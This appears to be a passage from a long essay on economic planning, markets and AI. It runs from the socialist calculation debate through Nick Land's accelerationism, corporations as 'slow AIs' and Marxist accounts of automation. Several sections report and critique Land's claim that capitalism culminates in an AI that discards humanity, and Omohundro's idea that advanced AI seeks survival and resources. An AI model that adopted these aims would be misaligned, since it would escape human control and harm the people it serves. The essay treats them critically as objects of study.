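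One of Mises's examples was a railway. Suppose planners can run the line through a hill, which takes 100 tons of steel and 2,000 days of work, or around it, which takes 300 tons and 1,000 days. If steel costs £4 a ton and a day's work £1, the tunnel costs £2,400 and the longer route £2,200. If steel costs £6, the tunnel is cheaper, at £2,600 against £2,800. Planners who knew only the tons and the days could not tell which route would leave more steel and labour for other uses.

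Mises thought a lone farmer could choose between hunting and raising cattle without such arithmetic, but that in a complex economy "the mind of one man alone" was too weak. Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, point out that this argument is about the limit of what a human mind can compute, so a machine might overcome that limit.

Mises also considered labor time, which Marx had proposed, as a substitute for prices. He rejected it because it ignores natural resources and because an hour of one person's work is not equal to an hour of another's. Cottrell and Cockshott, who favor socialist planning, reply that he judged market prices much more leniently. A firm can lower its costs by using up a resource that is cheap now and will run out later, yet Mises held that calculation in money "always suffices" for practical purposes. They are right about the double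 standard, but their criticism does not show how planners could price goods such as steel.

### Finding a price by trial and error

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange answered that planners could find a price for steel without a steel market. In his scheme, a planning board announces a price and tells the managers of every enterprise to take it as given. The managers choose the cheapest way to produce, and they expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. The board raises the price of steel if managers ask for more than the steelworks offer at that price, and lowers it if steel piles up.

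Suppose that at a price of *p* pounds a ton, users want 100 − 10*p* tons of steel a week and the steelworks are willing to make 10*p*. The board raises the price by £0.025 for every ton of shortage. The price starts at £3, where users want 70 tons and the steelworks offer 30. The shortage is 40 tons, so the board raises the price by £1 to £4. The shortage is then 20 tons, and the price rises to £4.50, then £4.75, then about £4.88. Each new price is *p* + 0.025 × (100 − 20*p*), or 2.5 + 0.5*p*. Each step halves the gap between the price and £5, where users want 50 tons and the steelworks make 50.

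The board needs to know only how many tons are missing, not the two formulas. A steel dealer in an ordinary market does much the same when he runs out of stock and raises his price. Lange took the idea from the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, who described markets as reaching a balance between supply and demand by trial and error.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

Friedrich Hayek had objected that no one could in practice solve the thousands of equations that describe an economy, but Lange's board seemed to get around that. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) shifted the argument from solving the equations to getting the facts that go into them. A shipper knows which steamer will sail half empty this week, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Hayek argued that such knowledge cannot reach a central board as statistics, because statisticians have to lump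 together things that differ in place and quality. Much of it is also hard to put into words, and people learn it only by doing a job for years.

Hayek thought that prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, tin becomes more expensive, its users buy less, and makers of substitutes get more orders. Hardly any of these people know what happened, and they don't need to. Hayek compared them to engineers watching a few dials, and called the price system a kind of telecommunications.

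A price carries little information, so it can leave out what someone needs to know. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise cannot tell from it whether the shortage will last a month or ten years, which matters if he is considering building a factory that uses aluminum instead.

Hayek wrote that people guided by prices "usually do not know why they are made to do what they do". Marx had said almost the same of producers ruled by the movement of their products, but he meant it as an accusation, while Hayek called it a marvel. They largely agree about what happens and disagree about how much it harms people. The users of tin only have to buy a little less of it, whereas the linen weaver found out that there was too much linen when her weekly income fell from 12 shillings to 2.

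### A computer from before electronics

Lange returned to the debate in an essay published in 1967, two years after his death. Governments had electronic computers by the time he wrote it. If he were rewriting his old essay, Lange wrote, he would put the equations on a computer and have the solution in less than a second. The market, with its slow groping, now looked to him like "a computing device of the preelectronic age". He added that the market's calculations also hurt people, since every price change on the way to a balance makes some of them richer and others poorer. A computer can test prices without changing anyone's income.

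He still saw uses for the market, because some problems might be too large for any computer and shops already distributed consumer goods well enough. But he thought market prices were a poor guide to long-term investment, because they reflect present conditions and investment changes those conditions, as when the television industry created demand for television sets.

This answers Hayek's earlier objection about solving the equations better than his later one about knowledge. A computer can solve for the price of steel only after someone tells it how much steel people would buy at each price, and most buyers have never worked that out.

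### When prices never settle

In the 1930s Lange assumed that trial and error leads to the right prices. In the 1967 essay he admitted it might not. If the board in the steel example raised the price by £0.10 for each missing ton instead of £0.025, the price would jump from £3 to £7. A surplus of 40 tons would then bring it back to £3, and it would keep swinging between the two. At £0.12 a ton, the swings would get wider each time.

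A more cautious board could fix that, but the American economist Herbert Scarf showed in 1960 that caution is not always enough. His examples can be illustrated with bread, butter and jam. One person owns 12 portions of bread and wants equal amounts of bread and butter. Another owns 12 of butter and wants equal amounts of butter and jam. A third owns 12 of jam and wants equal amounts of jam and bread. If all three goods cost £1 a portion, each person sells half of what they have, and supply matches demand for every good.

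Now suppose bread costs £2. Its owner has £24 worth of goods and can afford 8 portions each of bread and butter. The butter owner takes 6 each of butter and jam, and the jam owner can afford only 4 each of jam and bread. Together they want 12 portions of bread, which is exactly the supply, although bread is the one good with the wrong price. They want 14 of butter and 10 of jam. The rule therefore leaves the price of bread unchanged, raises the price of butter and lowers the price of jam, and soon other markets are out of balance. In Scarf's model, prices circle the balanced ones forever without reaching them.

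Prices do settle in some economies, such as those where a rise in the price of any good leads people to buy more of the others, as when coffee drinkers switch to tea. But computer scientists have since shown that for economies like Scarf's, where people want goods in fixed proportions, finding the balancing prices belongs to a family of problems for which they know no fast general method. Markets face the same difficulty, because a computer could imitate every step their traders take.

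Real traders do not wait for balancing prices. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), describes Rob Axtell's result that people trading in pairs get close to a balance in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of goods. This is faster than any central method Shalizi knew of. But where the traders end up depends on who happened to trade with whom first. So a market can compute quickly, but it may not be solving the equations Lange had in mind.

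### Seventeen minutes or a thousand years

Cottrell and Cockshott argued in 1993 that computers had become fast enough to plan a whole economy. Their method starts from a table of what each product takes to make. Suppose a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal, a ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel, and planners want 95 tons of steel for other uses. That takes 47.5 tons of coal. Mining the coal takes another 4.75 tons of steel, which takes another 2.375 tons of coal, and so on. The additions shrink quickly, and the totals approach 100 tons of steel and 50 tons of coal. The same table shows how much labor goes into each product, directly and through its materials, and they wanted to use these amounts of labor in place of prices.

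They assumed 10 million products, close to one estimate of the number in the Soviet economy. The textbook way of solving so many equations takes about 10²¹ calculations, or 1.5 million years on a mid-1980s supercomputer. Adding up in rounds, as with the coal and steel, reduces this to about three years. If each product also needs only about 100 others directly, the program can skip the rest and finish in 17 minutes.

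Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, accepted this kind of arithmetic but objected that adding up what a plan needs is the easy part. He was replying to an earlier paper by Cockshott, *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*. The method assumes that someone has already decided how much of each good to make and that there is only one way to make it. But a steelworks may be able to save coal by using more electricity. It then has the same problem as Mises's railway planners, because whether it should make the switch depends on what coal and electricity are worth elsewhere, and that depends on all the other choices in the economy.

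Linear programming, which the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich pioneered, can make such choices. Once someone has assigned a value to each product, it finds the plan that produces the most value from limited resources. The best methods Shalizi knew of take a number of steps that grows roughly as *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to decide. He generously assumed that a computer could plan 12 million products in one second. But the plan must also specify where each product goes, because a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion quantities, 1,000 times as many, and the computer needs about 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

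Settling for a slightly worse plan would save very little time, because the number of steps hardly depends on precision. Nor would it help to compute only the prices and leave the rest to managers, since no known method finds the prices any faster than the plan. Fixed costs make matters worse. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs a good deal even if it carries nobody, and there is no fast general method for problems with costs like that. (Shalizi notes that they also spoil the proofs that markets find the best result.)

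Both sets of numbers can be right because they are for different tasks. Checking that a plan adds up might take minutes, while finding the best plan might take centuries. A sensible government would want something in between, a plan that is good enough. Shalizi suspected that finding such a plan is about as hard as finding the best one, but he could find no research on the question. He called the obstacles a matter of "scale, not principle". His estimate of a thousand years is based on a worst-case guarantee for methods from 2012. Real economies may be easier to plan than the worst case, though he saw no reason to count on it.

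One could make the task manageable by splitting it among separate computers. But every piece needs labor, so the computers would have to coordinate, perhaps through prices. Shalizi observes that each computer would then be very much like a firm. Existing economies already work somewhat like this. Shalizi borrows an image from Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, of a visitor from Mars whose telescope shows organizations as green areas and market trades as red lines between them. The visitor would see mostly green in both America and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organizations that plan.

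A firm can plan because it has a simple measure of success, its profit. Planners for a whole country have to decide the relative worth of millions of goods, such as how many towels a diaper is worth. Cottrell and Cockshott would leave some of these decisions to consumers, who would earn certificates for hours worked and spend them on goods, and production would follow what they bought. Shalizi could not see how exchanging tokens for goods differs from a market. One difference is that in Marx's version nobody can use the certificates to buy a factory or hire a worker, so they cannot become capital.

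### What AI changes

*Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) favors planning and treats computation as a solved problem, but it calls the objection about knowledge "still very valid". Shalizi's figures suggest that it was premature to consider computation solved. Recent AI is relevant mostly to the objection about knowledge.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI can turn local know-how into data that a head office can copy. In one example, a café manager has learned what her neighborhood likes to eat. As long as that knowledge exists only in her head, it is better for her to own the café, because she then has more reason to keep learning. Once software can extract it from sales records, it may be better for the chain to own the café. Suppose that on her own she could get a fifth of what her extra effort would yield together with the head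 office. In their model, central ownership is then sure to be more efficient if running the cafés jointly multiplies the value of that effort by more than 1.6. They expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers.

Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that much of a franchise's unspoken knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while the local manager follows a manual. AI could give her the head office's skills and let her leave the franchise. He also doubts that a model of firms supports conclusions about socialism. The café example can support either side, and the outcome will depend largely on who owns the sales records and the software trained on them. Warehouse pickers, for instance, do not own the data their scanners collect.

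*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner and a market in the same simulated economy of 150 industries. On a combined measure of unmet needs, inequality, pollution and other harms, where lower is better, the planner averaged 0.10 and the market 0.31. But the paper warns against relying on this result, which is more a test of the software than of planning. The planner used the table of what each industry needs from the others, and the market's firms did not. In a typical run, about 41 percent of the industries had no firms, and the program fixed the planner's rights violations at zero.

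Better computers also do not make the data accurate. *Input-output analysis with a sphere packing approach* (2026) points out that the best plan under linear programming uses some resources to the limit, so a small error in the wrong direction makes it unworkable. Errors may also be deliberate. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell recall that provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated their harvests. The central government took crops based on the exaggerated figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Farrell and Shalizi expect that if an AI system reads officials' reports, the officials will likewise write what makes them look good to it.

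They accept that language models can help with Hayek's problem. Papers in a Nebraska field office may be valuable when combined with figures from Florida, and a model can now combine them. But a model can only use information that is already in a file somewhere. The shipper's knowledge of this week's half-empty steamer may soon be recorded that way. No file will contain what people would think of a product that nobody has made yet, because somebody has to make it to find out.

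### Large models as a social technology

Farrell and Shalizi think of AI less as a planner than as something like a market or a bureaucracy. AI researchers had joked that language models were like shoggoths, the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories. In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, Farrell and Shalizi replied that people have lived for centuries among such monsters, namely markets and bureaucracies. Their 2026 essay develops the comparison through what they call coarse-graining, which means summarizing something complicated by keeping a few features and dropping the rest. A price summarizes the circumstances of production in this way, a census category summarizes people's lives, and a language model summarizes an enormous body of text.

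Every summary leaves something out, so it can favor some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose wheat needs a score of 60 to count as first grade. The owner of a grain elevator buys a bushel scoring 70 at the first-grade price and one scoring 50 at the lower second-grade price. He mixes them and sells two bushels of first grade. Farmers felt that the elevator owners were robbing them, but they had trouble explaining how, because the grades looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have even more trouble explaining what AI does to them, because nobody fully understands which details a model drops. Developers train models to do well on average, often at the expense of rare cases, so people with unusual circumstances have the most to fear.

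Farrell and Shalizi do not see large models as on their way to becoming agents. They write that markets and bureaucracies, like present AI, lack "anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality", even though people have always talked about them as if they had plans. They therefore find it more useful to ask whom a model's simplifications help or hurt than what the model wants.

People who see AI agents as pursuing goals can object that a system can both summarize the world and have aims. Farrell and Shalizi say that every organism works with coarse-grainings. Macaques, one of their examples, keep track of who would win a fight, and they also have aims. So the fact that a language model compresses text does not show that it has no aims.

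Comparing AI to a library or a market also works better for a model that only predicts text than for an agent. Developers reward many models for finishing tasks, then connect them to tools and let them work for hours. If an agent has to book a train and the railway's website is down, it may look for another site or write to the station. It tries different methods to reach the same result, which is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal. A market also gets around obstacles, but it does so through the people in it. If a government caps the price of bread, a black market appears because particular bakers and customers want to trade, whereas the agent has no such people inside it looking for another way to book the train.

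Farrell and Shalizi answer part of this. They point out that an optimizer adjusts a model during training, but the model is not itself an optimizer. They also cite Hägele and colleagues, who found that models tend to become "hot messes" the longer they reason. This is a good reason to doubt that today's models single-mindedly maximize anything, but a weaker reason to think they have no goals, since people also contradict themselves and lose track while pursuing goals. We need experiments on a given model to learn how stable its goals are, because we can't infer that from its resemblance to a market.

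### Calculating without aiming

The comparison works better as a reason not to attribute aims to markets just because they calculate. What a market calculates depends on how much money each person has. Suppose a shop has one pint of milk left. A mother offers her last 3 pence for it because her baby is hungry, and a rich man offers 6 pence because his cat likes milk. The cat gets the milk, though nobody in the shop thinks it matters more than the baby. Shalizi wrote that under such an arrangement the whims of the rich count for more than the needs of the poor, and he blamed the inequality rather than exchange itself. If the two had similar incomes, the mother would probably outbid the man.

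Under certain assumptions, competitive prices lead to the same allocation that a planner would choose to maximize a weighted total of everyone's satisfaction, with larger weights for people who have more to spend. But nobody chose those weights. A tax that moved money from the rich man to the mother would change them. The rich man might try to reverse the change, but the market has no mechanism for restoring the old weights.

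Profit cannot be the aim of the whole economy either. A firm can sensibly try to increase its profit, because profit is a claim on things that other people make. Shalizi points out that it makes no sense for an economy "to maximize its claims on itself".

Shalizi nevertheless thinks Marx was right on a fundamental point, that people made the market but each of them faces it as an "autonomous and deeply alien force". He adds that a bureaucracy can feel just as alien, as can a democracy to its own citizens, because each results from the actions of more people than anyone can follow. Marx hoped that a common plan would make people's relations with one another easy to understand. Shalizi expects people to go on living among such powers, and would have markets, governments and other institutions keep one another in check.

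Prices can reflect a future shortage because particular people foresee it. If frost kills much of the wheat in spring, merchants hold back grain that they expect to sell for more in winter. Bread becomes more expensive months before the barns are empty, so people eat less of it and the grain lasts longer. If the merchants all misjudge the harvest, the price will be wrong too, and the market has no other way to plan for the shortage.

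## Nick Land and others on capital and corporations as artificial intelligence

Merchants' forecasts can move prices before anything has happened, and the British philosopher Nick Land builds a theory of history on this power of the expected future. He argues that capitalism and artificial intelligence are one process, which uses people as its material until it can do without them. In a short talk, *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he said this was the only question that had guided his interests for twenty years. ("Teleological" means concerning ends, so the claim is that capitalism and AI are heading toward the same end.)

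Land taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, and his essays from that time mix philosophy with science fiction and horror. They seldom argue step by step. Together with his later, plainer writings, they amount to roughly this argument:

1. Capital is a loop in which gains pay for better means of making gains.
2. Markets direct money to whatever makes the loop run faster, and increasingly that is machine intelligence.
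3. The loop needs people only for what machines cannot yet do.
4. The growth of capital and the creation of AI are therefore a single process, and it ends in a machine intelligence that has no need of people.

### Thermostats and runaway growth

The first step relies on a distinction between two kinds of feedback, which Land explains in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, an essay of 2017. Negative feedback keeps a quantity near a fixed level, as a thermostat does. Positive feedback drives it further and further away. One equation covers both. Let *d* be the distance between the quantity and the fixed level, and let *g* be the fraction by which each round changes that distance:

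*d* (next round) = (1 + *g*) × *d* (this round)

If a room is 8 degrees too cold and the heating closes half the gap every ten minutes, *g* is −0.5, and the gap shrinks from 8 degrees to 4, 2 and 1. Lange's planning board approached the price of steel in the same way. If *g* is positive, the gap grows. For a merchant who reinvests a 10 percent profit, the fixed level is zero and *g* is 0.1, so £100 becomes £110 and then £121.

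Land believes that *g* itself rises, because firms spend part of their gains on technology that makes the next gains easier. If the merchant's profit rate starts at 10 percent and rises by one percentage point each round, he has £386 after ten rounds, compared with £259 at a steady 10 percent. This is what Land means by acceleration. He writes that the loop "grows in order to grow", and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

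Land sees most of politics as a set of thermostats attached to this loop. His examples in *Teleoplexy*, his contribution to Mackay and Avanessian's *#ACCELERATE#* (2014), include central banking, social justice and the balance of power between states. In the talk of the same year, he added people who work on AI safety. He was struck by how closely their wish to contain AI matched the older wish to regulate markets.

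### Does the loop favor intelligence?

Land invented the word "teleoplexy" for purposes that have become twisted. People make tools for their own ends, but more and more production goes into improving the tools, until "Means of production become the ends of production". He thinks markets steer this process toward intelligence because they reward whatever is more productive and competitive. According to The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, he also borrows the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's idea that an advanced AI will tend to seek survival, resources and more effective thinking, because these help it achieve whatever goal it has. Firms are similar in that a cleverer method helps them whether they spin yarn or insure ships.

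This shows that intelligence is useful, but Land needs a stronger claim. An owner pays for intelligence only while it brings in more than it costs. If a landlord earns 10 percent from rents and a software company would earn him 5, he keeps his money in property. Firms can also profit by lobbying a government or by selling something addictive. The loop therefore selects for profit, and for intelligence only when it raises profit.

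e-flux's *Escape Velocities* made a related objection, that capitalism had failed to deliver the upheaval Land expected and offered only "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". That has aged badly. In 2025, the construction of AI infrastructure accounted for almost 40 percent of US economic growth, according to *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), a report in The New Yorker. Investors evidently expect machine intelligence to pay. Land was right to take AI seriously in the early 1990s, but that does not make him right about the cause. The US military funded much of the early research on computers and networks, and it wanted weapons and communications, not a return on its money.

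### Clay, DNA and people

In *Machinic Desire* (1993), Land used a theory about the origin of life to explain how people could be a temporary stage. The chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith had suggested that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were clay crystals. In his theory, variation and selection among the crystals eventually produced parts of what became DNA. These carbon molecules depended entirely on the crystals at first, but gradually took over the copying until the crystals were no longer needed. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec thought that machines were starting to replace people in the same way, and Land agreed.

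If the theory is correct, one kind of thing can build its own replacement without any plan. But the carbon molecules could do without clay only once they could copy themselves unaided, which a spinning machine cannot do. In *CyberGothic*, an essay reprinted alongside *Machinic Desire*, Land conceded that even very complex technical systems still cannot reproduce on their own and so depend on human society.

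### How the future can act on the present

Land's best-known claim, also from 1993, is that the history of capitalism is "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that has to assemble itself from the resources of its enemy, humanity. Taken literally, this means that a machine that does not exist yet is causing things to happen now. According to The New World, Land does believe in causes that work backward in time, and some of his writing encourages that reading. *Teleoplexy* allows a more sensible reading. Land points out there that the price of an asset includes forecasts, so values that do not yet exist acquire "a power of command" over what people do today.

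Investors might think an AI company with no product has a one in ten chance of being worth £10 billion in ten years, and that otherwise it will be worth nothing. The average of these outcomes is £1 billion, which is worth about £463 million today to investors who want a return of 8 percent a year. The company could sell shares at that valuation and spend the money on engineers and computers, so in a sense the future company would be paying for its own construction.

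Yet every cause here comes before its effect, because investors act on what they believe now. If they have judged the odds correctly, nine out of ten such companies will fail after hiring engineers too. The successful companies that investors hoped those nine would become cannot have caused the hiring, because they will never exist.

Beliefs about the future can also come true because people act on them, which Land calls hyperstition. If the engineers' early work raises the chance of success to one in five, the company's value doubles to £926 million and it can hire more engineers. A belief can come true this way only if what it predicts is possible. Investors have funded perpetual motion machines, for example, but none has worked.

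### Where Land parts from Marx

Marx would have recognized much of this. Like him, Land refuses to explain capitalism by greed, and he asks what could be more impersonal than a rich man's effort to double $10 billion. But Marx described the rule of products over their producers because he wanted to end it, and Land welcomes it. The 2017 essay quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx supported free trade because it "hastens the social revolution", by which he meant a revolution by workers. In *Machinic Desire*, the forces of production carry out the revolution by themselves and socialism only gets in their way. Land compares abolishing markets to rescue the economy from capital to removing workers' cortexes to cure them of false consciousness.

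This outlook is called accelerationism, the view that the way to deal with capitalism is to speed up the changes it brings. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams set out a left-wing version in a 2013 manifesto, proposing to keep the technological acceleration and drop the capitalism. Land replied that this is impossible, because anything able to keep feeding the acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital". That makes his claim true by definition. If a socialist government built an AI that went on to design better AIs, Land would have to call the project capital, so it would not count against his prediction that the left cannot accelerate.

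### Growth without an aim

An avalanche grows by positive feedback, since the snow it picks up makes it heavier, so it picks up more. When it reaches level ground, it stops rather than changing course to keep going. A thermostat is closer to having an aim, because it brings the room back to 20 degrees whether someone has opened a window or lit a fire. Land's own contrast between the two kinds of feedback therefore counts against him, because the runaway loop he describes as having a purpose is the kind that has no target.

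Land answers this in *Teleoplexy*, saying that the purpose he means is indistinguishable from what biologists call teleonomy, the apparent purpose of things nobody designed, such as hearts. This is defensible, and it fits the way capital shifts toward firms that reinvest. But "It grows in order to grow" then means little more than that it grows, and the end that capital supposedly shares with AI is just wherever the process leads.

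Capital's runaway growth may not lead to superintelligence. Runaway processes can exhaust what sustains them, and Land himself writes that explosions can last only in "the most radically anomalous cases". Tuomas (2022), in *Akseleracijos ekstazė*, raises the climate crisis as an objection to Land's vision, since growth may ruin the conditions it depends on before superintelligence arrives. Tuomas also finds Land selective about his main source, the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In 1972 they suggested that revolutionaries might "accelerate the process" of the market instead of withdrawing from it. They later warned that this kind of upheaval can do harm, but Land dismissed the warning.

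The loop also depends on law. Investors buy shares in the AI company because courts will enforce their claim to its profits, and the company can plan because its customers have to honor their contracts. Lyddon's *notes towards an accelerationist theology* quotes an early book in which Land acknowledged that political intervention has always been part of the development of capitalist economies. He meant that it held competition back. But states also supply property rights, and without those there would be nothing to compete for. If courts stopped enforcing debts, lenders would stop lending, however advanced the machines were.

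*Teleoplexy* even accepts that a state or a large company might abort the process. This concession is sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that mankind is only a host.

### Fascination in place of criticism

The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word "accelerationism", and e-flux notes that he meant it as a criticism. Tyler's *The Future Takes Care of Itself* reports Noys's complaint that accelerationists present the destructive speed of capitalism as thrilling. Tyler adds that labor, law and colonial violence are overlooked once capital is treated as an inhuman intelligence choosing its own future. Such an account would attribute a warehouse picker's rising target to capital itself and leave out the manager who approved the formula for setting it.

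A person could accept everything Land says about how capitalism works and still hate it, so Noys's complaint does not refute Land's description. It does expose a gap in the argument, because Land moves from the claim that nobody can stop the process to the claim that "The process is not to be critiqued". Nobody can stop aging either, but people still have good reason to dislike it and to treat its effects.

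### Land's readers in San Francisco

Land left Warwick in 1998, later moved to Shanghai, and became a leading writer of the anti-democratic far right. He now favors authoritarian city-states and holds views about ethnic groups that he calls "race realism". His admirers in the technology business include Marc Andreessen, one of its best-known investors, who has called Land his favorite philosopher.

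*Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes a party for Land in San Francisco that drew about a hundred people. The founder of Midjourney, an AI image generator, hosted it, and several guests said they worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. The musician Grimes asked Land whether people could direct the machines toward human ends. Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful".

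The reporter heard no particularly right-wing sympathies in the guests' questions and thought they seemed unsure about what they were building. A party is weak evidence of what AI companies will do. Many AI workers also signed the July 2026 letter on pacing development, which Land would presumably see as another attempt to hold the process in check, as a thermostat does with temperature.

### Corporations as slow AIs

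Other writers make a milder claim about single companies, which doesn't depend on the idea of an invasion from the future. Kuipers (2012), a computer scientist, argued that people already share the planet with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations, which states create by law. He thought the danger from robots was very small and wanted clearer rights and duties for corporations. The political theorist David Runciman extends the comparison to states in *The Handover* (2023).

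The science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a talk in December 2017. According to Boing Boing (2017), he meant that they are machines for maximizing one kind of growth at the expense of every moral consideration. Stross thought that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of the businesses they nominally run.

In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang thought it odd that such a clever machine would never step back and ask whether this was a good idea. He called the ability to do so insight, and observed that corporations lack it too. He granted that people run corporations and are capable of insight, but said that capitalism does not reward them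 for using it. He concluded that the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon was more worrying than superintelligence.

In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted the likeness between corporations and AI. Facebook's staff know that people value time with their friends in person, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a future AI might be in the same position. But he denied that the likeness is a reason to think such an AI will never exist. By the same logic, he argued, nobody will ever build a fusion power plant because it would resemble a star. Alexander also pointed out that the fear of superintelligence started with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, not with Silicon Valley executives.

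Some of Alexander's readers protested that Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI to do it. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also said that the fears need not reflect any real threat, and Alexander's objection applies to that claim. Chiang's comparison even undermines his point about insight. If a company full of thoughtful people can keep pursuing market share, a system can contain plenty of intelligence and still not reconsider its goal.

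### What a company can't do

Bostrom and Yudkowsky object instead that companies are not intelligent in the way the two fear AI will be. Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks as people do but much faster, quality superintelligence thinks better, and collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* places corporations closest to the collective kind, though Bostrom reserves even that term for systems far more powerful than any existing group of people.

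A company does best when it can divide up a task. A hundred translators can translate a very long book in about a hundredth of the time one would need. Adding people helps less when a problem requires a single new idea, because at least one of them must be able to think of it. If each of a hundred mathematicians independently has a 1 percent chance of finding the idea, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will. If none of them is capable of finding it, hiring a hundred more with the same ability won't help.

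One reader of the article on LessWrong replied that many ordinary minds, if organized cleverly enough, might work like a greater one. This does happen to some extent, since teams design airliners that no single engineer could. But coordination takes more time as a group grows. The number of pairs who might need to talk to each other rises from 45 in a group of ten to 4,950 in a group of a hundred.

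Software is also easier to copy. A company cannot duplicate an outstanding engineer, but once a developer has trained a model that can do her work, the developer can run as many copies as it has computers for. Faster chips will speed up every copy.

The slow AI comparison explains goals better than the reply from Bostrom and Yudkowsky does. It shows how an organization can pursue a numerical target that few of its members care about, and why telling those members about the damage may change nothing. The reply is more useful for understanding why experience with companies may be a poor guide to controlling AI. Britain's factory laws went unenforced for decades, but the country still had time to appoint inspectors because mill owners thought no faster than members of Parliament did.

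A company also depends on its staff, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a newspaper. If it replaced most of them with AI agents, it could keep the same goal without that restraint, and it would no longer be slow.

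## Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff on AI as capital without human labor

A company that replaced its staff with AI agents would still need people outside it to buy its products and make its supplies. In *Inhuman Power* (2019), the media scholars Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff suggested that capital might be able to do without those people too if AI came to match human intelligence in every domain. The title comes from Marx's 1844 remark that an inhuman power rules over everything, and the book describes AI as "the power of autonomous capital".

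Nick Land expects a similar outcome and welcomes it. Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues see AI as a weapon that capital uses against workers, and they want to stop the process. They think only a communist revolution can keep it from making humanity obsolete or turning people into an enhanced species that works for wages until the end of the universe.

"Weapon" and "autonomous power" describe different stages of Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff's account. Owners now use AI as a weapon, buying it to save on wages. In the last stage, capital is an autonomous power that no longer needs workers or owners.

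### AI as a new kind of electricity

Marx used the term "general conditions of production" for the technologies and institutions that all businesses in a place and time rely on. A mill owner, for instance, sends his yarn to port on a railway he did not build. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng called AI "the new electricity". *Inhuman Power* takes up this comparison, arguing that AI would become a general condition of production if every business came to buy perception and reasoning as it buys electricity. The book calls AI in this role the "means of cognition", a term modeled on Marx's means of communication and transport.

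Infrastructure need not be free. Dyer-Witheford pointed out in a 2019 interview (DigiLabour's *Dyer-Witheford*) that tycoons made millions from railways, and said that the large AI companies hope to sell something other businesses can't manage without. Giving software away can help them, because programmers who learn a company's free tools often later rent its computers. Dyer-Witheford seems to have been right about who would control the supply, since three companies dominate businesses' use of language models.

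In 2019 few businesses outside the technology industry used much AI. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues called this early phase "actually-existing AI-capitalism", after a phrase for the Soviet bloc, and warned that it might collapse as the bloc had. Some Marxists still doubt that a new kind of economy is on the way. Timcke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, argues that the surge of investment in AI is mostly a response to a crisis of profitability. Both sides could be right, since many investors in British railways lost their money in the 1840s, yet businesses still came to depend on the railways.

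Comparing AI to electricity understates what is new about AI. A mill that switched to electric power still needed clerks to write its letters, but a mill that buys AI may not need them. This is why Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff expect AI to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour".

### AI inside and outside the workplace

Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues also examine AI in daily life, using the Italian Marxist idea of the "social factory", in which capital organizes homes, shops and schools as well as workplaces. The same company may use AI to direct its warehouse workers and to choose which advertisements they see at home. What people click on then helps train the next system.

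The people who build AI include highly paid data scientists and workers who earn very little for cleaning and labeling data. Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020) quotes the book's warning that they "may both be working themselves out of a job". Dyer-Witheford expected any general loss of jobs to come as a "slow tsunami", mixed up with ordinary booms and slumps.

Left-wing accelerationists hope that automation will free people from work and that the state will pay everyone a basic income. In the interview, Dyer-Witheford objected that this would leave people "entirely disempowered" under a much stronger capitalism. The objection is serious because people who live on a state payment have no work to withhold, whereas spinners can stop a mill by striking. People could still vote, but how much power that gave them would depend on whether governments still needed their work and taxes.

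According to Bozkurt's (2023) review, also titled *Inhuman Power*, the book's alternative is collective ownership of AI, with workers taking part in its design. Dyer-Witheford would also slow economic growth and rely less on AI, but he presented this as a personal view that his co-authors might not share.

### Why full automation is a problem for Marx

In Marx's theory, a machine passes its own value on to its products and adds nothing more. If a £1,000 loom wears out after weaving 10,000 yards, it adds two shillings to the value of each yard. Only living labor adds more value than it costs. Marx therefore measured the rate of profit as

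*s* / (*c* + *v*)

where *c* is spending on machines and materials, *v* is spending on wages and *s* is surplus value.

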